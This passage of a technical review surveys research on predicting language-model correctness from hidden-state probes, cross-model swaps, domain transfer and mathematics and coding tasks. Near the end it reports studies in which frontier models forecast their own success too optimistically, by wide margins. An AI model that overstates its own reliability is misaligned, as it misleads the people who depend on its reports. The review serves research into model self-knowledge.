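Ashuach and colleagues argue that ordinary swaps can hide model-side information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their experiments, two models of similar size were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on another 40, and each alone is right on 10. Suppose also that a probe on B's hidden states predicts perfectly whether B will succeed but contains no other information about A. This probe has an AUROC of 0.80 as a predictor of A's success. Someone who compared it with a good probe on A's own hidden states might find no difference and conclude that A's hidden states contain no information about A's success that B's lack.

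On the 20 questions where the models disagree, A succeeds exactly when B fails, so the probe on B ranks every pair in the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0. A perfect probe on A would still have an AUROC of 1.

Ashuach and colleagues applied this test to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained linear probes to predict each model's success, some on its own hidden states and some on those of the other models. They trained on all kinds of questions and limited only the test to disagreements. If they had also limited the training data to disagreements, a probe could have learned that one model always succeeds when the other fails, and reversed the signal.

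On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over another model's, which matches the MMLU results. Gemma was a partial exception, because probes on its own hidden states did slightly better on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so it probably represents questions better in general.

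The next table shows results on disagreements. Each entry is the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, each at its best layer. These figures come from an extended experiment that added the larger Qwen 3 32B. HotpotQA questions require combining facts, and here they are given without the documents that normally come with them.

| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
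|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.056 | +0.081 | +0.035 | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.065 | +0.030 | +0.042 | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.033 | +0.039 | +0.031 | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.005 | +0.012 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

On the three factual datasets, each model's own probe does better than a probe on any other model. General quality can't explain this, because if one model simply represented questions better, its probe would do best for every target model. In the main experiment, which excluded the 32B model, the advantage was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It also appeared when Ashuach and colleagues used small neural networks instead of linear probes.

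There is no such advantage on mathematics. The results on MATH are close to zero, and on GSM1K the probes on other models do better for the three smaller models. The GSM1K figures are noisy because each pair of the three smaller models disagrees on only 142 to 216 problems. But each pair disagrees on more than 2,500 MATH problems, so a lack of data can't explain that result. A probe on another language model seems to predict the difficulty of a mathematics problem about as well as a probe on the model that has to solve it.

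The advantage on factual questions also depends on the layer. It is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and tends to grow after that. Ashuach and colleagues point out that we would expect this pattern if the signal came from the model retrieving a fact, which happens gradually as it processes the question. No layer shows a consistent advantage in mathematics.

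The effect is small, however. The paper also reports each gap as a percentage of the distance between the other model's AUROC and 1, which lets us calculate the AUROCs. For Llama on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.030 is 6.0% of that distance, so the best probe on another model has an AUROC of about 0.50 and Llama's own probe has about 0.53. Across all four models and the three factual datasets, the own-model AUROCs range from about 0.53 to 0.61. A probe on a model's own hidden states is therefore only slightly better than chance at predicting which of the disputed questions that model will get right.

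Even this small gap may overstate how much a model's own hidden states add. As the invented example shows, information about B's success is misleading on these questions and lowers the AUROC of a probe on B, which may account for part of the gap. That would still be evidence of model-side information, because the AUROC would fall this way only if B's hidden states contained something specific to B. But the gap doesn't measure the gain from reading the right model's hidden states on an ordinary mix of questions. On the full test sets, that gain was usually close to zero.

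Ashuach and colleagues consider another explanation, that disputed questions are harder and difficulty somehow favours a model's own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally. The lack of a gap on MATH supports them, since its disputed problems were selected in the same way.

### When the topic is a cause of knowledge

Topic is one reason a model knows some things and not others, although these controls treat it as a distraction. A model trained on little history will have stored few historical facts, so a predictor that gives history questions low scores is responding to a real cause of failure, even though the text-only baseline counts all of this as question-side information.

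The same is true of individual names. When Ashuach and colleagues cut factual questions down to their names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance, depending on the dataset. Fame is a cue in the question's text, but it is also a reason a model has stored a fact. Subtracting a text-only baseline can therefore underestimate how much of the model's knowledge the predictor tracks.

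A predictor that has only learned to associate history questions with failure has no basis for predicting failure on topics missing from its training data. If the predictor instead detects whether the model has retrieved a fact, it could still work on those topics.

Seo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has little knowledge of history except about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that uses only the topic would wrongly predict that the model will fail on a question about Lincoln. However, a text-only predictor could also learn that very famous people are exceptions. A clearer test would use two equally obscure people from the same period, only one of whom appeared in the model's training data. The wording of the questions would not show which person the model had learned about, so a predictor could separate them only by using the model's own state.

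## Whether different domains share one correctness signal

A predictor trained on trivia could fail on mathematics even if the model's hidden states contain a real signal of success in both domains, because the two signals may lie along different directions. Word problems do seem to have their own signal. The trivia-trained direction classifies GSM8K problems no better than chance, but a direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.67 on held-out problems. That signal could be only the general difficulty of a problem, but even so, the trivia-trained predictor does not detect it.

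### Comparing learned directions

Researchers look for a shared signal by training a predictor on each dataset and testing it on all of them. The results form a grid, with performance on held-out questions from the training dataset on the diagonal and transfer to other datasets in the remaining cells. A shared signal would give high values throughout the grid, while separate signals or dataset-specific cues would give high values only on the diagonal.

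Researchers also compare the directions themselves, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose again that hidden states have only two entries, and that the correctness directions are (3, 4) for trivia, (4, 3) for cities and (4, −3) for arithmetic. All three have length 5, so the cosine between trivia and cities is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the cosine between trivia and arithmetic is (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

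A correctness direction runs from the average for wrong answers to the average for right answers. Along the trivia direction, the two averages for cities are 24/5 = 4.8 apart, almost their full distance of 5. The two averages for arithmetic are 0 apart, so the trivia direction gives right and wrong arithmetic answers the same average score, even though arithmetic's own direction separates them well.

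For values in between, suppose that a domain's own direction has an AUROC of 0.80 and that hidden states scatter in a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to it would have an AUROC of 0.66 on that domain, and one with a cosine of 0.15 would have an AUROC of 0.55.

Real hidden states scatter very unequally, which can make the plain cosine misleading. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. But if the first entry varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with 0.1, both scores depend almost entirely on the first entry, and the two directions rank questions in nearly the same order. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

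cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test data, and in the example it is 0.998. For truthfulness probes, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across domains, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. A low plain cosine is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than a failed transfer test.

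### Evidence for separate signals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared question-only directions from six datasets. Each direction worked reasonably well on held-out questions from its own dataset, although the medals direction was often the weakest. Transfer between the small datasets was uneven. The directions for cities and birth years were partly aligned with each other and with the trivia direction, but most other pairs were nearly orthogonal.

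TriviaQA's direction transferred best overall, except to medals and GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that varied questions give a probe fewer cues that are specific to one dataset. For example, a probe trained only on Olympic medals could learn that the model does badly on early Games, which wouldn't help it predict correctness on questions about cities. TriviaQA's size probably isn't the reason, since a small part of it worked as well as the whole. A more serious concern is that the researchers also used TriviaQA to choose the layer.

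Predictors for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between more pairs of datasets than those for any other model in the study. This may mean that larger models have a correctness direction that is more consistent across datasets, but it was the only model of its size.

The other evidence for separate signals comes mostly from judges, which read the model's state after it has answered. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied individual neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons are enough to predict false answers to general questions. Vaddi and Vaddi measured each neuron's contribution as its activation times the length of its output weight vector. For each domain, they trained a logistic regression on these contributions that sets most of its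 own weights to zero, leaving a small set of "hallucination neurons".

They did this for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in six domains. The table shows the average AUROC across the models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
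| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The classifiers' average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and every model shows a gap of at least 0.16. Code adds little to the comparison because classifiers trained on code hardly work even on code.

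Transfer between law and science is the exception, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains require structured reasoning. But the transfer may reflect a shared format, since both datasets are multiple-choice, while the finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence and the code task is to decide whether a function has a security flaw.

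Some classifiers did much worse than chance on a new domain. For Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as the same neurons predicting errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The cause could be simpler. The classifiers' features seem to come from the answer itself, because different prompts gave identical features whenever the model gave the same answer. A classifier for a yes-or-no task could therefore learn that "yes" is usually wrong and rank answers backwards in a domain where "yes" is usually right. Some test sets are also small. The smallest has 26 questions, which gives the AUROC a standard error of at least 0.11.

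The results don't show that each domain has its own mechanism for producing errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three of the models, the rate of false answers in the same domain changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The selection is also unstable. Retraining with a different random seed produced sets of neurons with an average overlap of 0.47 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set).

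*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) also found separate signals, using hidden states instead of neurons. Its "mean shift" is calculated like the correctness direction, with the sign reversed. But the datasets supply the answers, and the hidden state comes from the answer's last token. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this direction alone detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.834 within a dataset. Removing it from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

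Lee and colleagues compared the directions from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The cosines were at most 0.154 and averaged 0.116. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions would average about 0.013, so the directions seem to overlap somewhat, but hidden states don't vary equally in all 4,000 dimensions. "The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis" puts the effective number of dimensions below 100 for its own data, and random directions in 100 dimensions would average about 0.08. If the same holds here, much of the apparent overlap could be chance.

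### Different kinds of error or different datasets

Lee and colleagues argue that the directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of error, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of what a source said. To test this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with no question categories in common and computed a direction for each. The average cosine between the halves was 0.849, about seven times the average between datasets. They conclude that features unrelated to truth, such as formatting or labelling rules, are not the main reason for the low cosines between datasets.

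The split rules out noisy estimates, which would have lowered the cosine between the halves too, and a change of topic, which evidently doesn't turn the direction much. But both halves have the same style of question and answer and the same labelling rules, so an artefact of TruthfulQA would produce a high cosine between them, just as a shared kind of error would.

Lee and colleagues have better evidence that the direction captures more than superficial features. Answer length as a predictor had an AUROC of at most 0.610. In one model, pushing hidden states along the TruthfulQA direction made its choices on that dataset less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful. This suggests that the direction affects the model's answers, but it doesn't explain why other datasets have different directions.

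*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes that separate true statements from false ones, and measures how much of their transfer a classifier could match from wording alone. Probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") judged translations from Spanish with 0.97 accuracy in models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. The wording-only classifier's accuracy was 0.49, so shared wording can't explain this transfer.

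Probes trained only on "larger than" statements, however, transferred poorly to "smaller than" statements. The wording-only classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, possibly because it had learned that statements beginning with a large number are usually true, a rule that reverses when the comparison does. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.07, while the one on the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.55. Depending on its training data, a probe can therefore rely on a signal that transfers to translations or on a cue specific to its training statements.

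### Evidence for a shared signal

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer by discarding most of the hidden state. At each layer, they apply the model's output layer separately to the hidden state, to what the attention part has just added to it, and to what the feed-forward part has just added. From each resulting set of next-token probabilities, they keep only the entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A small neural network uses these numbers, 84 for a model with 28 layers, to judge an answer already in the text.

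The table shows average AUROCs for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks. ICR Probe uses one number per layer, based on how the layer updates the hidden state, and SAPLMA uses the hidden states themselves.

| Method | Same benchmark | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

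TriLens had an AUROC of at least 0.79 in all 12 transfers. This is strong evidence that wrong answers share some detectable signal, at least in question answering. The benchmarks include no mathematics or code, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the method will transfer everywhere. TriviaQA was their weakest source of training data, with an average AUROC of 0.826 on the other benchmarks, but it was the best source for the question-only predictors of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Its advantage may therefore not apply to judges.

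In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between prompts instead of domains. They took questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the prompt and looked for ones it now got wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate answers. Other prompts imitated a hesitant user, described a weak student taking a test, or gave ordinary assistant instructions.

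For any two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the questions the model got wrong under at least one were wrong under both. Yet a linear probe trained on the mistakes from one kind of prompt lost less than 5% of its performance on another, so it had not simply learned which questions were difficult under one prompt. But the questions came from the same dataset and all the mistakes involved facts the model could recall, so the result can't show that recall and calculation share a signal.

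Transfer may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on three datasets and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the more common outcome. When tested on another dataset, Llama's probes kept 81% of this margin, averaging 15.2 percentage points instead of 18.9. For Qwen and Gemma, the average margin became negative. As with the trivia thresholds, this doesn't necessarily mean the probes failed to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

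### What changes once there is an answer

Among the studies of separate and shared signals whose timing is clear, only the grid from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues directly tests question-only predictors. A judge that sees the answer can also use how well it fits the question. For example, if the text says that the polar bear is Greenland's national animal, the answer will be unsurprising to a model that knows this. TriLens may transfer well because surprise at a wrong answer looks similar in many domains. A question-only predictor can't use this signal, so TriLens's success doesn't show that such a predictor could transfer equally well.

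Judges can also learn from differences that are absent from a question-only predictor's input. For example, a dataset's false answers may have their own style, which a probe on the last token of an answer can learn. The source of the answers also matters. In a small test on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues applied a direction trained on supplied answers to answers the model had generated, and the AUROC was 0.477. That direction was almost orthogonal to one trained on the generated answers (cosine −0.095), even though the dataset was the same. Low cosines between judges are therefore weak evidence that question-only predictors need a different direction for every domain.

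### Three explanations for failed transfer

One explanation is that recalling a fact and reasoning through a problem are different computations, with different signs of success. The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K fits this explanation, as do results from *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which uses directions to choose between candidate answers. A direction trained on school science questions improved answers to world history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points, but made answers worse on tasks that test whether a continuation makes sense. However, a simple division between recall and reasoning doesn't explain why the trivia direction transfers so well to bare arithmetic, or why the directions for medals and cities were not clearly aligned even though both tasks require recalling a country.

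Dataset artefacts could explain the low cosines among factual datasets, the better transfer from varied trivia, and transfers that are worse than chance. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while one trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. That score is so high that the HaluEval probe may have learned how the false answers in that dataset are worded. But artefacts alone don't easily explain why a trivia-trained direction beats a text-only baseline on birth years and cities.

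The remaining possibility is that the domains share a signal that a linear probe misses when it is trained on one dataset. The probe might rely on a stronger cue specific to that dataset, or read a layer where the shared signal isn't yet available. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows the effect of layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

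Other evidence suggests that cues specific to each dataset hide a common signal. "The Confidence Manifold" trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on a held-out one. In three models, this raised the AUROC on two datasets by 23 to 42 percentage points compared with single-dataset training. Using a more flexible probe instead of a linear one is less promising, since Srey and colleagues found that more powerful classifiers generally transferred worse.

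An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the computation and the format independently. It would need recall questions and calculation questions, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, with similar base rates in all four sets. Researchers would train a direction on each set using activations from before the model answers, choose the layer separately for each transfer, and compare scores on the same test questions. If the computation matters most, directions should transfer between the two recall sets and between the two calculation sets. If artefacts matter most, directions should transfer between sets with the same format. If there is a shared signal that single-dataset training misses, directions from single sets should transfer poorly, but a direction trained on any three sets should work on the fourth. That direction would also have to beat a text-only baseline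 trained on the same three sets, because the four sets might share only signs of difficulty visible in the text.

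## Predicting success on mathematics and coding problems before the attempt

A predictor trained on trivia does little better than chance on word problems, but a predictor can also learn from a model's own record of successes and failures in mathematics or programming. Predicting whether a model will solve a problem differs from predicting whether it will recall a fact, because a model that has just finished reading a competition problem has taken none of the steps that will decide whether it succeeds. After reading a trivia question, it may already have retrieved the fact, and its hidden state can contain traces of it.

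Small differences in per-step reliability have large effects on how often a model solves a multi-step problem. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model has a 98% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will solve the problem 67% of the time. At 95% per step, it will solve it only 36% of the time.

Chance also limits how well any predictor can do. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of problems range evenly from 0 to 1, and a researcher grades one sampled answer per problem. A predictor that knew every success rate exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.83, because a single answer sometimes differs from the model's usual result on that problem.

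### Four definitions of success

The target also depends on how the developer runs the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues use the expected success rate, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, which is the same quantity as P(IK). They also use three yes-or-no labels: greedy success (the greedy answer is right), majority vote (the most frequent of K sampled answers is right), and Pass@K (at least one of K sampled answers is right).

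These labels can differ for the same problem. If the expected success rate is 0.4, the probability that at least one of five samples is right is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The probability that the majority vote is right depends on how often the wrong answers match. It is 0.32 if they are all the same, because the right answer then needs three of the five votes. If they are all different, two votes are enough, and the probability is about 0.71 when ties break at random.

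### Probes trained on mathematics and on code

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. These were general, mathematical and coding versions of Qwen 2.5; a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason at length; and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, LiveCodeBench, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

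A separate linear probe was trained for each model and dataset. Each probe reads the hidden state at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the end of the question and the start of the model's turn. The layer and token were chosen using validation problems.

Two text-only baselines used the same labels. One uses only the number of words in the problem. The other, TF-IDF, counts how often each word occurs and gives more weight to words that are rare in other problems. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether the majority vote over five samples is correct in mathematics, and whether at least one of five attempts succeeds on LiveCodeBench.

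| Model | Test set | Solved | Probe | Word frequency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 76% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 83% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 86% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 95% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
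| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The code probes have the highest AUROCs, but word frequencies in the problem text are enough to match most of their improvement over chance. For the 3-billion-parameter coder, word frequencies achieve 88% of that improvement. The remaining gap of 0.05 is uncertain because the model solved only about 48 of the 341 test problems, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.03. For the DeepSeek model, word frequencies do slightly better than the probe. GPT-OSS-20B solves over three quarters of the problems, and its success is harder to predict with either method, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.71 for the probe and about 0.65 for word frequencies.

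Word frequencies also predict success well on MATH but not on GSM8K, like the names and nouns Ashuach and colleagues tested. The probe's lead on GSM8K is therefore better evidence than its performance on MATH that hidden states contain information beyond vocabulary, although a more capable text-based predictor might detect it too.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a LiveCodeBench problem would be correct. The model solved 40% of the 444 problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out problems, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Di Cicco then removed the part of each hidden-state entry predicted by prompt length and retrained the probe on the remainder. It still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the probe's success. But the paper has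 no baseline for vocabulary or for the benchmark's easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe could score well by recognising the tier.

Text can also help predict success on longer programming tasks. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) predict whether a coding agent will succeed on a new task without reading the agent's hidden states. Their inputs include the problem statement and the code to change, but also the test cases and a correct solution, which a user would not normally have before the attempt.

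### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Probes may detect how hard a problem is for people instead of how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on about 4,000 AMC problems with difficulty scores from item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates a problem's difficulty based on which students solved it. They trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict each model's expected success rate. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and true values, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

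| Target and method | Qwen Math 1.5B | Qwen Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequency | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success rate, word frequency | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

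A linear probe on a model's hidden states can predict how difficult a problem is for humans more accurately than it can predict the model's own success rate. Noisy labels explain part of this gap for GPT-OSS. Its success rates come from only five samples per problem, so they can take just six values, and many problems tie at 100% when the model solves nearly everything. The Qwen models' success rates come from 50 samples per problem, so noise can't account for most of the difference between 0.85 for human difficulty and 0.64 for success rate.

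Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that each model encodes its own notion of difficulty. At every reasoning level, their success probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. As the reasoning level rose, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

The probe could still be measuring how hard problems are for language models in general, although these results show that it doesn't simply measure how hard they are for humans. It learned from GPT-OSS's successes and failures, while the human scores contain no information about any model. A probe on another model's hidden states could have learned from the same labels. In the swaps by Ashuach and colleagues, such probes did about as well on MATH as probes on the model's own hidden states.

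GPT-OSS also produces longer reasoning on problems that students find harder, including many that it solves reliably. This pattern becomes stronger at higher reasoning levels.

### Longer reasoning and weaker predictions

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 0.78 at the low reasoning level to 0.64 at the high level, while accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. The accuracy is for MATH alone, but the AUROC is an unweighted average across MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The next table shows each dataset separately and adds AMC, which is not part of the average.

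| Test set | Problems | Solved, low | Solved, high | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose to 92.0%, the probe did not get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME. GPT-OSS fails only two of the 30 AIME problems at the high level, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on how the probe ranks those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. AMC provides better evidence of a decline because its test set still contains nearly 500 failures at the high level.

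One possible explanation, though the results give it little support, is that the information is still in the hidden state but no longer lies along a single direction. Lugoloobi and colleagues favour this explanation for yes-or-no success because a small neural network averaged 0.76 at the high level, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the whole advantage comes from AIME, where the network scored 0.858. It did worse than the linear probe on both MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610). On AMC success rates at the high level, its rank correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

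The probes may also have had too few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has 640 problems, so it would contain about 250 failures at the low reasoning level and 100 at the high one. MATH has 6,000 training problems and would still contain about 480 failures at the high level, which may be why its AUROC held up. Results on GSM8K also suggest this. At the medium level, a probe trained on MATH reached 0.725 on GSM8K, while one trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.629 in the same experiment. The MATH-trained probe stayed between 0.69 and 0.73 on GSM8K at all three reasoning levels. The hidden states evidently contained a usable signal, but the GSM8K training data were too poor for a probe to learn it.

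A shortage of failures doesn't fully explain the decline, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fails on 8.6% of MATH problems, the same share as GPT-OSS at the medium level, but its probe reaches only 0.74, compared with 0.84 for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek's hidden state may contain less information about success before a long chain of reasoning, since the outcome depends more on the reasoning itself. To test the two explanations, researchers could train the probes for each reasoning level on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the scores still declined as reasoning increased, that would suggest that the hidden state contains less information about success.

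### Transfer within mathematics and to code

Probes trained on one kind of mathematics often work on another. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The GSM8K probe reaches 0.79 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for the MATH probe. Both transfer scores are much higher than the 0.50 to 0.60 that directions trained on trivia reached on GSM8K, although the models and prompts differ.

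Transfer is weaker for models that reason at length. For GPT-OSS, probes trained on GSM8K score between 0.54 and 0.66 on MATH, far below the roughly 0.85 for probes trained on MATH itself. For the DeepSeek model, the MATH probe scores 0.52 on GSM8K, which is close to chance.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code, and there seems to be no published test of it. They ran both GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model on MATH and LiveCodeBench, so the test would involve little more than applying each model's MATH probes to its LiveCodeBench hidden states. The probes would have to beat a word-frequency baseline also trained only on mathematics, and success would have to be defined the same way for both datasets.

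Some evidence of transfer between coding benchmarks comes from probes that read an agent's hidden states while it works. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used such probes to predict the outcome of edits better than chance up to roughly 25 steps before the agent made them. The probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining. But by the time of these predictions, the agent may have read the code and seen test results, which a question-only predictor cannot use.

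### Asking frontier models to forecast their own success

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of proprietary frontier models, so they usually ask the model to estimate its chance of success as a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this for 1,140 short Python tasks with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

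In another experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine coding contracts in turn, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more with experience, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly improved at telling which contracts they could complete.

Forecasts are weak on longer tasks too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes across several files of a real software project. Before any attempt, an agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run or edit the code. The last column of the table shows the Brier score from always forecasting the model's actual success rate across the tasks.

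| Model | Solved | Average forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three sets of forecasts are worse than a constant forecast. Overconfidence causes much of the error, and labeled examples could correct it, but the forecasts also rank problems poorly. The 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so neither is clearly better than chance. The models did no better when they reviewed a finished solution, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58.

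Newer models are still overconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points, with Gemini 4 Argon's the furthest off. A model forecasting before the run would have had even less information.

Nobody has tested probes and self-forecasts on the same model and tasks here, so these figures don't show that probes are better. LiveCodeBench's problems range from easy to hard, which makes them easier to rank than SWE-bench Pro's. As with probes, it is unclear whether self-forecasts contain anything specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on four kinds of test, including one of capability. The frontier models' predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well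 as their own, which suggests that the predictions relied on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

### Reading the first steps of the reasoning

If success depends on steps the model has not yet taken, a predictor might do better after the first few of them. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and he kept only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

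The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. But those probabilities are a weak measure of how hard a question is, so for a test on 1,164 new questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline. These included prompt length, the number of reasoning steps required, and the correct option, which would be unknown in practice.

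| Predictor on the new questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
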